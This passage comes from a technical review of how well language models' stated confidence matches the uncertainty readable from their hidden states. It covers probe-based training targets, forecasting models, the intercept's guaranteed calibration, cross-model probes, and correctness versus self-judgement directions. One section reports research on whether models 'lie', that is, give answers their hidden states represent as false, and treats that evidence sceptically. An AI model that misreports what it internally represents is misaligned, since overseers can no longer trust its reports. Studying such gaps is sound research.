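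To find out why, Xi and colleagues built two hybrid sets of scores. The first ranked the replies by empirical accuracy but used the probe's less extreme values. The student trained on it was no better calibrated on unfamiliar questions than before (ECE 0.233). The second kept the probe's ranking but used the empirical accuracy values, and training on it lowered the ECE to 0.145. So the benefit came mostly from how the probe ranked the replies.

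Nearly all of that benefit (92%, measured by Brier score) came from questions that the students almost never answered correctly. On those questions, the student trained on empirical accuracy gave its answers an average confidence of 29%, compared with 18% for the student trained on the probe's ranking. Even on its own training questions, when empirical accuracy was near zero, its stated confidence missed the target by 0.27 on average, twice as much as that of the students trained on the probe's ranking.

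The researchers argue that a student can learn only what is detectable in its own hidden states. The probe's score is computed from a hidden state, so the student can learn the same pattern and apply it to new questions. Empirical accuracy also reflects facts that the hidden state does not encode, such as which confident beliefs happen to be false, and the student has to memorise these question by question. On this account, the training taught the student to state information that was already present in the model.

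This explanation is plausible but not proved. The student began as a base model while the probe read the post-trained one, so the explanation assumes that the two models represent reliability similarly. A variant that began from the post-trained Qwen did nearly as well, with an ECE of 0.031 on TriviaQA and 0.135 elsewhere, which makes the assumption more credible and suggests that post-training had not made the information inaccessible.

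A model can also learn calibrated confidence from targets other than probe scores. ConfTuner, a rival method, trains the final confidence score directly on right and wrong answers, using a version of the Brier score as the penalty. On the unfamiliar sets, its ECE (0.125) was slightly higher than that of the student trained on the probe's scores, but its AUROC (0.815) was better. However, when ConfTuner's replies also mentioned a confidence during the reasoning, the final score differed from it by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the student.

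The researchers also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded calibration as well as correctness. After 437 steps, Qwen's average stated confidence was still above 90%. They did little tuning, so the failure may be due more to their settings than to reinforcement learning itself.

### Forecasts and readings during reasoning

Questions about future events make a useful contrast because a model cannot remember the answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained from Qwen3-8B with an RLVR-style method. The model received a question about the news, usually with several retrieved articles, and wrote out its reasoning, an answer and a probability. The prompt stated that a Brier rule would determine the score, which gave an explicit incentive for honest probabilities.

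The probe in this study took in the whole sequence of hidden states up to a chosen point. If X is a table with one row for each of N tokens, the probe first computes

φ(X) = (1/N) (XL)ᵀ(XR),

where L and R are trained matrices that reduce each hidden state to 64 numbers. The result is a 64 by 64 table that records which features of the hidden states tend to occur together over the text. A linear layer turns this table into a probability. Such a probe has more than 500,000 trained numbers, compared with 5,121 for the Qwen probe of Xi and colleagues, so it has more room to learn patterns of its own.

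The probe had an ECE of 0.044 on 3,020 rollouts (complete runs of reasoning and answer, ten for each of 302 questions), compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Both had an AUROC of about 0.76. The stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5 but too high above it. Forecasts with a stated probability of 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 came true 44% of the time.

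Here the model's self-report discriminated about as well as the probe, but it was too high at the upper end. This is much closer to a pure distortion of scale than the results for factual questions are. The probe was still better calibrated on two sets of questions from other news sources, though by a smaller margin (0.064 against 0.089 for sports, and 0.140 against 0.178 for Al Jazeera).

Sarfati and colleagues also probed the forecaster at seven points from the start of its reasoning to the end. A probe on the prompt alone already reached an AUROC of about 0.76. The stated confidence seems to settle early too. When a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster answered without reasoning, its average confidence on each question had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the confidence it gave after reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

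Results differ on other kinds of questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared probes before and after the model worked out its solution, and the later probes had lower calibration error at most layers. The probes also beat stated confidence in all three of the paper's domains, cutting ECE nearly in half on factual recall and logical reasoning. This fits the *CALIBER* results on mathematics problems. The forecaster, by contrast, had most of its evidence in the prompt.

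To test whether the forecaster's probe responds to that evidence, Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from the prompt and, in a separate test, inserted a misleading one. Over 1,792 such changes, the sizes of the shifts in the probe's estimate and in the stated probability had a rank correlation of 0.57, and the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the stated probability by more than five percentage points but left no detectable trace in the written reasoning. The probe moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 79% of these cases. In this model, the probe and the stated probability evidently respond to much of the same information, even when the reasoning does not mention it.

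Two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, stated much less calibrated confidence on the same kind of forecasts. Their ECEs were 0.287 and 0.255, compared with 0.054 and 0.102 for probes. The probes' AUROCs were also about 0.1 higher. But both models sometimes drafted an answer or a probability in the text available to the probe. After the researchers removed those cases, the probe's AUROC advantage remained clear for GLM-4.5-Air but became uncertain for GLM-4.7-Flash, which had only 423 rollouts left.

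### A test on competition mathematics

Sarfati and colleagues examined whether a probe still helps on mathematics problems after a model has been trained to state calibrated confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B with the method from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, which rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. They fitted probes on about 4,000 ordinary problems and tested them on 580 solutions to problems from the AIME and AMC, two American mathematics competitions. The probes read the hidden state just before the final answer.

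| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best other method | ECE, probe | ECE, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B as released | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-8B after calibration training | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

The best alternative to the probe on AUROC was the token probability of the whole response. On ECE, it was recalibrated token probability for the first model and recalibrated stated confidence for the second. Calibration training therefore closed the gap in calibration but not in discrimination. Even a model trained directly to report its confidence accurately did not use some of the information in its hidden states.

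Sarfati and colleagues call the first model, Qwen3-8B, an "untrained base", but Qwen uses that name for its released post-trained model and publishes the base version as Qwen3-8B-Base. The comparison is therefore between two post-trained models and cannot show how post-training affected the probe's signal. The second model's probe was fitted partly on problems also used in that model's reinforcement learning, which may have affected its results.

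### Instruct models

Instruct models are tuned to follow instructions and usually answer without a long chain of reasoning. Their post-training normally includes SFT and often preference tuning, such as the DPO Meta used for Llama 3.1. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026) studied eight instruct models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Their average stated confidence was between about 95% and 99%, so it could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Linear probes separated the two with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88 on every model except the 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

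Cacioli then used the probes' scores as training targets, as Xi and colleagues did, but updated each instruct model with LoRA instead of starting again from its base version. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the trained stated confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. Where the figure exceeded 100%, the stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers better than the probe that supplied its targets, so a linear probe does not set an upper limit on what a model can report. At 70 billion parameters, the method closed only 66% of the gap, and the confidence signal came from the probabilities of the possible confidence tokens rather than the number the model wrote.

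These results mainly concern discrimination. Cacioli reports an ECE of 0.042, but only after Platt scaling, a correction that fits a slope and an offset to graded answers. Activation patching at the token where the model states its confidence transferred about 90% of the effect in either direction, while patching in the middle of the question had no effect. Cacioli attributes the original failure to routing, meaning the information existed but did not reach the place where the model produces its confidence. The patching results fit this account but do not identify which network components were responsible.

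Ji, Yu and colleagues provide further evidence in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. They found that a single direction in the hidden states governs how hesitant a model's wording is. A hidden state's position along that direction correlated only moderately with semantic uncertainty, which is high when repeated answers to a question differ in meaning. Inside the network, how uncertain a model sounds is therefore partly separate from how much its answers vary.

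A model may have no single internal measure of uncertainty to report. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each of 16 question sets, at every layer of nine models. Within a model, the classifiers' directions for different sets were often nearly orthogonal. A direction fitted on one set usually did little better than chance on another, although directions fitted on mathematics sets worked on other mathematics sets.

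Two of the nine models were instruct versions of base models in the same study. Cohen and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's representation of uncertainty, but their best-layer results support this for only one of the two pairs. Averaged over the 16 sets, the classifiers' accuracy rose from 68.7% to 72.5% in Llama 3.1 8B but barely changed in Qwen3-14B (72.3% to 72.0%). The study measured accuracy, which depends on how many of a model's answers are right, and did not test calibration. Its figures show no general loss of information about uncertainty after instruction tuning, but they are too coarse to rule out a small one.

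## How much of the calibration comes from fitting the probe

Fitting a probe to answers marked right or wrong guarantees some calibration, whatever the hidden states contain. A low ECE may therefore reflect the fitting more than any uncertainty inside the model.

### What the intercept guarantees

A logistic probe gives answer i the probability p_i = sigmoid(w·h_i + b). Let y_i be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise

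L = −Σ_i [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)].

A small increase in the intercept b changes each answer's term at the rate p_i − y_i. At the minimum these changes must cancel:

∂L/∂b = Σ_i (p_i − y_i) = 0.

The probe's average forecast on its training data therefore equals the accuracy on that data. Researchers often penalize large values of w to limit overfitting, but the equality still holds as long as the penalty excludes b. The hidden states do not appear in the equation. Statisticians call this result the balance property, and Wüthrich (2026) stresses in *The Balance Property* that it holds however the data arose. The *Probability calibration* page of the software library scikit-learn cites this property to explain why logistic regression tends to give well-calibrated predictions.

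If w has no penalty either, the same cancellation holds for every feature. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) points out that the average forecast then matches the average outcome within each category that the features encode. A probe on hidden states that encode only a question's topic could therefore match the average accuracy on every topic. This match is guaranteed only on the training data, but it holds approximately on new questions of the same kind if the probe has not overfitted. *Calibration*, a paper on medical risk prediction, ranks this kind of match between averages as the least demanding of four levels of calibration.

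Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and always states 95% confidence. Its ECE is 0.25. If we fit a probe to random numbers instead of hidden states, with enough examples or a strong penalty, w shrinks to almost zero and b settles at log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so the probe gives 70% every time. The probe's ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score also improves, from 0.27 to 0.21.

### What would count as evidence

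The Brier score helps here because it splits into three parts. If the confidences within each bin are nearly equal, then

Brier ≈ reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between each bin's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy ȳ, so it is high when the score separates good answers from bad ones. Uncertainty is ȳ(1 − ȳ), which does not depend on the score. The noise probe and the overconfident model both have a resolution of zero and an uncertainty of 0.21. They differ only in reliability (0 for the probe, 0.0625 for the model), the part that fitting an intercept can fix.

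*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) shows that two confidence signals can have nearly the same ECE but differ in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. On 842 questions put to small Qwen2.5 models, calibrated stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033 and a probe had an ECE of 0.034. But the probe had higher resolution (0.052 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.152 against 0.171). The stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%.

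A high AUROC is also not enough to show that a probe judges particular answers, because a forecast based only on the question's difficulty can achieve one. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which such a forecast had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. The probe must also distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

Testing a probe where accuracy has changed is more informative than testing it on more questions like the training ones. Imagine a model that gets 90% of familiar questions right and 10% of obscure ones. In the training set 80% of questions are familiar, so accuracy is 74%. In a new set only 20% are familiar, and accuracy is 26%. Here are three scores, each perfectly calibrated on the training set:

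| Score | ECE, training set | ECE, new set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 for every question | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.10 for half of the obscure questions, 0.81 for everything else | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.10 for obscure questions, 0.90 for familiar ones | 0 | 0 |

The middle score is no longer calibrated because its upper group now contains mostly obscure questions, and only 37% of the answers in that group are right. A score stays calibrated after the change only if it already reflects whatever distinguishes the two sets. Even a very good score can lose its calibration if the training set had no questions of the new kind.

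A fair comparison also gives stated confidence the same help as the probe, by recalibrating it on the same marked answers.

### EntityQuestions and the constant forecast

The derivation applies to the Qwen probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, which was trained with a penalty only on w. Since 73.5% of the probe's training answers were right, its average forecast on them had to be about 0.735. The table compares the probe with a constant forecast of 0.735 and with stated confidence recalibrated on the same TriviaQA questions. The probe's figures come from a second evaluation run and differ slightly from its main results.

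| Question set | Accuracy | ECE, constant 0.735 | ECE, recalibrated stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.468 | 0.267 | 0.022 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.295 | 0.245 | 0.074 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 6.6% | 0.669 | 0.310 | 0.089 |

On TriviaQA the constant has the lowest ECE of the three, so the probe's good calibration there is not evidence of anything inside the model. On EntityQuestions, however, the probe's ECE is 0.022. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the probe's average forecast must have fallen to within 0.022 of the accuracy, 0.267. The intercept is the same for every question, so this drop must have come from the hidden states.

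The probe also separated likely correct answers from likely wrong ones within EntityQuestions. Its resolution was 0.098 out of an uncertainty of 0.196, so it accounted for half of the variation in correctness, while stated confidence accounted for about a fifth. On SimpleQA Verified, the probe's resolution was only 0.004 out of 0.061, or about 7%.

The probe therefore meets all three conditions on EntityQuestions. It discriminates well, has low ECE after a large fall in accuracy, and clearly beats stated confidence recalibrated on the same labels. It may still have responded to how obscure a question's subject was instead of the model's memory of the fact.

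A probe does not always stay calibrated after such a change. The same probe had an ECE of 0.398 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems on which 94.4% of the scored answers were right. Always predicting 0.735 would have given an ECE of 0.209. The probe still ranked answers well (AUROC 0.864). The objection about fitting does not apply to BaseCal, which calibrates an assistant against its base version without using correctness labels.

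### When the output probabilities already contain the verdict

Before calling a probe's information hidden, researchers should also compare the probe with the model's output probabilities, which many developers can read without access to hidden states. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) makes this comparison on tasks with exact labels and one-word answers.

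The main task used 30 patterns of logical proof, each written out in 20 subject areas. The model was given the premises and a candidate conclusion and had to answer YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it didn't. Half of the 1,200 candidates were valid. The others each differed from a valid conclusion by one change in meaning, such as a negation or two swapped names.

The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states, tested on proof patterns left out of the fitting, had an AUROC of 0.964. This looks like a striking case of hidden knowledge. But Villuri and colleagues then computed the margin between the model's own scores for the two words,

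m = z_YES − z_NO,

and found that it separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, with no training at all.

A model restricted to these two words answers YES whenever the margin m is above zero. Both scores are linear functions of the final hidden state, so the model's readout works like a linear probe with a fixed direction and a threshold at zero. In Qwen3-0.6B, every margin was positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Valid conclusions mostly had higher margins than invalid ones, but the answer was YES for all of them.

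Moving the threshold recovered most of the lost accuracy. When the researchers chose a single threshold using 29 proof patterns and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for each pattern, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid. Four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to about 81%. They moved the average margin almost exactly to the threshold and largely preserved the order of the margins (rank correlation 0.79). Kadavath and colleagues similarly corrected their RLHF model's calibration by adjusting a single temperature.

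| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choice limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC, margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one in free replies because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither word, not because of the threshold. In a wider test of five models from three families, the researchers varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options. Across 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved away from the threshold (rank correlation −0.93), but how well the margins ranked conclusions changed much less.

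Internal access helped in some conditions. The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 in the smallest model and about 0.01 in the two larger ones, which is small but probably real. The probe correctly classified 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model misjudged. The advantage was largest on a second task, in which Qwen3-0.6B had to check where an ant would end up after a few moves on a grid. With two or three moves, the probe's AUROC was 0.704 and the margin's was 0.587. With four to six moves, they were 0.581 and 0.538, so there was little signal for either to detect. Internal access thus helped most when the model had partly computed the answer but its output scores reflected this poorly.

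Arbitrary answer labels caused another kind of failure. When "B" meant that the conclusion followed and "A" that it did not, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with the options in one order. This ranking is almost perfectly backwards, so it has to be reversed, and no choice of threshold can do that. Reversing it again requires only the output scores and a few marked answers.

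Some of the probe's success on the logic task came from how plausible a conclusion sounded. A probe still had an AUROC of 0.817 when the premises were removed from the prompt. On conclusions with swapped roles, which used the same words as the valid ones, the probe without premises fell to 0.592, while a probe with premises reached 0.915. The probe therefore picked up real logical judgements, but plausibility inflated its overall AUROC of 0.964.

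When the models had to write their own conclusions, probes lost their advantage. Ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness better than the 4-billion-parameter model's hidden states did (AUROC 0.947 against 0.818 under strict grading). These models often failed by writing fragments, so their errors were easy to see in the text.

The bad threshold was present before post-training. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B also answered YES almost every time, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above the threshold and an AUROC of 0.91. The base 4-billion-parameter model was already well centred. Villuri and colleagues could not tell whether post-training made the smaller model's offset worse, because the base and post-trained versions used different prompt formats.

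Given these results, the phrase "hidden knowledge" is less useful unless we specify what the knowledge is hidden from. The smallest model's verdict was missing from its text but mostly present in its output probabilities. This is almost purely a case of distortion, rather than loss or disuse. A developer who can read those probabilities would gain little from a probe on such a task.

It is less clear that the same holds for uncertainty about facts. Villuri and colleagues used artificial tasks and models of at most 8 billion parameters, and they measured ranking and accuracy, not ECE. They also discuss *Inside-Out*, a 2025 study of factual questions by Gekhman and colleagues, which found a 40% relative gap between scoring answers from hidden states and from token probabilities. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, the token probability of Qwen's TriviaQA answers had an AUROC of only 0.636, far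 below the probe's 0.948. But the probability of an answer's words differs from a yes-or-no judgement of whether the answer is correct, and Xi and colleagues left that judgement's margin out of their main comparison. If a recalibrated margin matched the probe on EntityQuestions, the information would be available in the output, though poorly reported.

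## Tests of what a correctness probe is reading

A probe can stay calibrated on new questions and outperform the model's output probabilities without detecting whether an answer is correct. Models are right more often on easy questions than hard ones and about famous people than obscure ones, and they tend to endorse their right answers when asked about them. A probe fitted to answers marked right or wrong will use whichever of these cues are present in its training data. Its score could therefore reflect a property of the question, whether the model would endorse the answer, or whether the answer is correct.

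### Difficulty, topic, fame and length

Some cues are in the question itself. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, found that the share of facts Llama 3 8B got right in one common test set leaned towards 0 in some topics and towards 1 in others. A probe can then predict many errors from the topic alone. The form of the question helps too, since a model that guesses gets half of all two-option questions right but almost no open ones. Seo and colleagues estimate the model's own contribution by subtraction:

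contribution of the model's state ≈ performance with hidden states − performance with question information alone

This may subtract too much. Models know more about famous subjects partly because those subjects appear more often in the training text, so removing everything that fame predicts also removes some of the model's information about what it knows.

Kazei (2026) made a comparison of this kind on small post-trained models in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. The rival classifiers used only the question's words, simple features such as its length and year, its topic, and a label for its expected difficulty. On 784 questions, Qwen3-1.7B's probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best of these classifiers, a difference within the noise. Among the 153 obscure questions, such as who won the Academy Award for best actor at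 the 1968 ceremony, the probe did 2.5 points worse.

In Llama 3.2 3B, however, the probe led by 21 to 25 points on two other sets of factual questions. Kazei points out that Llama 3's post-training included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it had answered confidently and wrongly, and that the Qwen3 and Gemma reports describe no such stage. Post-training may therefore have strengthened the signal in Llama, although these model families differ in many other ways.

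Question difficulty can also explain predictions made partway through the reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) probed a 2.6-billion-parameter model over its first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token probability. On 1,164 further questions, token probability combined with simple features of the question predicted success about as well as the probe. But when the model gave one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, which difficulty can't explain. A language model fine-tuned on the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so much of the signal was visible in the text.

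A correctness probe may also be picking up answer length, because wrong answers tend to be longer. *The First Token Knows* (2026) checks for this in a confidence score computed from the first token of the answer. On TriviaQA, the score's correlation with answer length was between −0.11 and −0.25 in three models. It shrank to between −0.05 and −0.18 once the analysis controlled for correctness, so correctness explains only part of the correlation.

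### Whether another model's hidden states work as well

A more general test controls for all the cues in the question at once, including cues researchers haven't identified. Researchers train two probes to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, one on that model's hidden states and the other on the hidden states of a different model reading the same question. If the first probe does better, the model has privileged access, meaning its hidden states contain information about its own success that the other model's hidden states lack.

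Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran this test on the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states did not consistently predict its success better than another model's did. Gemma's hidden states predicted its own success on factual questions slightly better than the other models' did, but they were also usually the best outside predictor of the other two models' success, so Gemma may just represent questions better.

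The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so one model's success was a good guide to another's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested the probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On all three factual sets, a model's own hidden states predicted its correctness slightly better than another model's did. When the comparison also included hidden states from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the three original models' advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC averaged over layers, and 0.030 to 0.081 at the best layer. The advantage appeared about a third of the way through the network and grew with depth, as expected if it came from retrieving particular facts. There was no such advantage in mathematics.

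Selecting questions this way probably exaggerates the gap, because where the two models differ, any sign in the outside model's hidden states that it will succeed is misleading for predicting whether the first model will succeed. Still, the gap could hardly arise unless at least some of the models carried information about their own success. The result also fits the small difference that Kadavath and colleagues found between their two models' heads.

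Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, reached a more sceptical conclusion by fine-tuning whole language models instead of fitting probes. Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B predicted about equally well from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. When they also saw the answer, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues then trained a single Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models. It predicted Llama-3.1-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.890, against 0.857 for a predictor trained only on Llama's answers. It also had an ECE of 0.029 on Qwen3-32B, whose answers it had never trained on, compared with 0.073 for Qwen3-32B's own yes-or-no probabilities.

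An estimator can therefore be well calibrated about a model without reading that model's hidden states. Similarly, in *Grounding Probes* (2026), probes detected answers unsupported by a supplied document with AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894, using the hidden states of four observer models that read the document and the answer but did not write the answer. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that a linear probe given only the input embeddings matched models' performance on several tests of introspection.

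These results show that a successful probe is weak evidence of self-knowledge, particularly in mathematics. They do not rule out internal uncertainty, because if two models both represent that a question is hard, neither will have an advantage over the other.

### Correctness and self-judgement

Even if a probe reads something specific to the model, it may be reading the model's opinion of its answer rather than the answer's correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this with four instruct models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a given film role, eight times per question. Lu paired one right answer with one wrong answer for each question that had drawn both. In a separate turn, the model judged whether each answer was correct. Lu kept a pair only if, for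 each answer, the model gave either "yes" or "no" a probability of at least 0.7.

Crossing correctness with self-judgement gives four cells:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

Lu took the hidden state at the last token of each answer, before the model had seen the request for a judgement, and averaged these states within each cell. From the four averages μ_A to μ_D, Lu computed three directions:

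W_mixed = μ_A − μ_D

W_judgement = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

W_correctness = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

The judgement direction compares endorsed with rejected answers, weighting right and wrong answers equally. The correctness direction compares right with wrong answers, weighting endorsed and rejected ones equally. Their sum, W_mixed, resembles what an ordinary probe learns when correctness and self-judgement mostly agree.

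Comparing scores in cells B and C can distinguish a probe that reads correctness from one that reads self-judgement. A probe that reads correctness should score the correct but rejected answers in B above the wrong but endorsed ones in C, and a probe that reads self-judgement should do the reverse. Cells A and D cannot separate the two, because either kind of probe should score A above D.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. The first is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the second is 2 for an endorsed answer and −2 for a rejected one. The mixed direction is then (2, 4), which scores A (correct, endorsed) at 10, C (wrong, endorsed) at 6, B (correct, rejected) at −6 and D (wrong, rejected) at −10. If A and D each contain 45 answers and B and C each contain 5, this direction predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.99, even though it ranks every wrong but endorsed answer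 above every correct but rejected one.

Lu found much the same pattern in real models. Even a direction fitted without self-judgement labels (the average of all right answers minus the average of all wrong ones) tended to rank C above B. When Lu fitted it on one subject and tested it on the other, the AUROC for this ranking was between 0.567 and 0.874 in all eight cases.

Lu fitted the judgement and correctness directions on one subject and applied them unchanged to the answers in cells B and C of the other. The next table gives the AUROC for separating endorsed from rejected answers in the judgement columns, and right from wrong answers in the correctness columns.

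| Model | Judgement, maths → films | Judgement, films → maths | Correctness, maths → films | Correctness, films → maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.670 | 0.300 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.572 | 0.222 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.781 | 0.286 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.776 | 0.167 | 0.441 |

The judgement direction worked in every case. The correctness direction was below chance in every case, so it too tended to score endorsed answers above correct ones. Within a single subject, it beat chance in only one of eight tests. This may be because models endorse their correct answers more firmly than their wrong ones, even above the 0.7 threshold. The difference between A and C would then still contain some self-judgement, although both cells hold only endorsed answers.

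The gap between the two directions remained when Lu controlled for answer length and the probability of the answer's tokens, and when Lu fitted the directions using only differences between two answers to the same question. In all 16 tests on MMLU and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the judgement direction was above chance and the correctness direction was below chance.

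A probe that behaves like this recovers the model's belief about its answer. This is still relevant to whether post-trained models keep their uncertainty, because uncertainty is a matter of belief. In all four models, the hidden state at the end of the answer contained information about a judgement the model had not yet made.

But the model's belief may be badly wrong, and a warning signal built on it will share its errors. In Lu's sample, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 1,719 of its 2,307 wrong mathematics answers, while Llama-3.1-8B rejected 915 of its 1,539 correct ones. A signal based on belief also cannot separate right answers from wrong ones when the model believes both equally. The Qwen probe of Xi and colleagues had the same weakness.

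Lu's sample differs greatly from ordinary use because it contains only questions that a model answered both correctly and incorrectly, and only judgements made with high confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, only 912 of the 17,856 film questions yielded a usable pair. Much of an ordinary probe's AUROC also comes from differences between questions, which Lu's pairing removes. Lu tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters. The directions were simple differences between averages, so the results do not rule out a more flexible probe that reads correctness separately.

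*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) offers some evidence from conversations that a probe's score follows the model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's truth. Tran fitted a probe to a model's first answers, then applied it unchanged after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, when the user only asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer, the score rose on 79 of 80 questions. It also rose when the model adopted a correct answer from the user, and it fell when the user talked the model out of a correct one. The pattern held on held-out questions in Qwen2.5-7B, and results from Llama-3-8B supported it after Tran cleaned up the answers, but it failed in four other models.

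### Why probes and answers disagree

Probes are often more accurate than the model's own answers, which may seem odd if they mostly read what the model represents as true. Some researchers took this gap as a sign that models "lie", meaning that they give answers their hidden states represent as false. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined the disagreements between probes and answers in two older base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of two-option questions.

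Liu and colleagues distinguished three cases. In "confabulation", the model gives a wrong answer while the probe's confidence is low. In "heterogeneity", the probe and the model are each better on different questions. In "deception", the probe is right and the model is wrong, both with high confidence, though Liu and colleagues do not claim that the model intends anything.

Confident contradictions were rare on two of the three sets and common only on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims, where the probe also made many errors. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on doubtful questions. On science questions, for example, GPT-J was right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6%, and a weighted average of their probabilities 90.5%. Because the average beat the probe, the probe must not have captured all the information behind the model's answers.

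Fine-tuning the model also shrank or reversed the probes' advantage. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on questions with their true answers, the model beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on the third set. These models are small and had no post-training, so the proportions may not apply to current assistants. But the study shows why disagreement between a probe and a model's output is, on its own, poor evidence that the model internally represents the right answer.

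### Features for uncertainty and features for error

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for separate signals of uncertainty and correctness inside Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They did not specify whether these were the base or post-trained versions. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the hidden state at each token as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For Llama, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the dictionary has 32,768 features.

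The researchers measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four options of an MMLU question:

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all four are equal. Patel and colleagues called the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy confident and the quarter with the highest entropy uncertain, and left out the rest. They labelled a feature as an uncertainty feature if it was more active on uncertain correct answers than on confident correct ones, and as an incorrectness feature if it was more active on confident wrong answers than on confident correct ones. They called features that met both conditions confounded. Llama had 700 features for uncertainty alone, 255 for incorrectness alone and 102 for both.

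They then set features to zero and measured the effect on the model's answers. Removing a single uncertainty feature near the end of Llama lowered accuracy by as much as 10.2 percentage points. Removing an incorrectness feature lowered it by 0.03 points on average, and classifiers based on these features predicted correctness about as well as chance. By contrast, three confounded features from one layer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 for output entropy.

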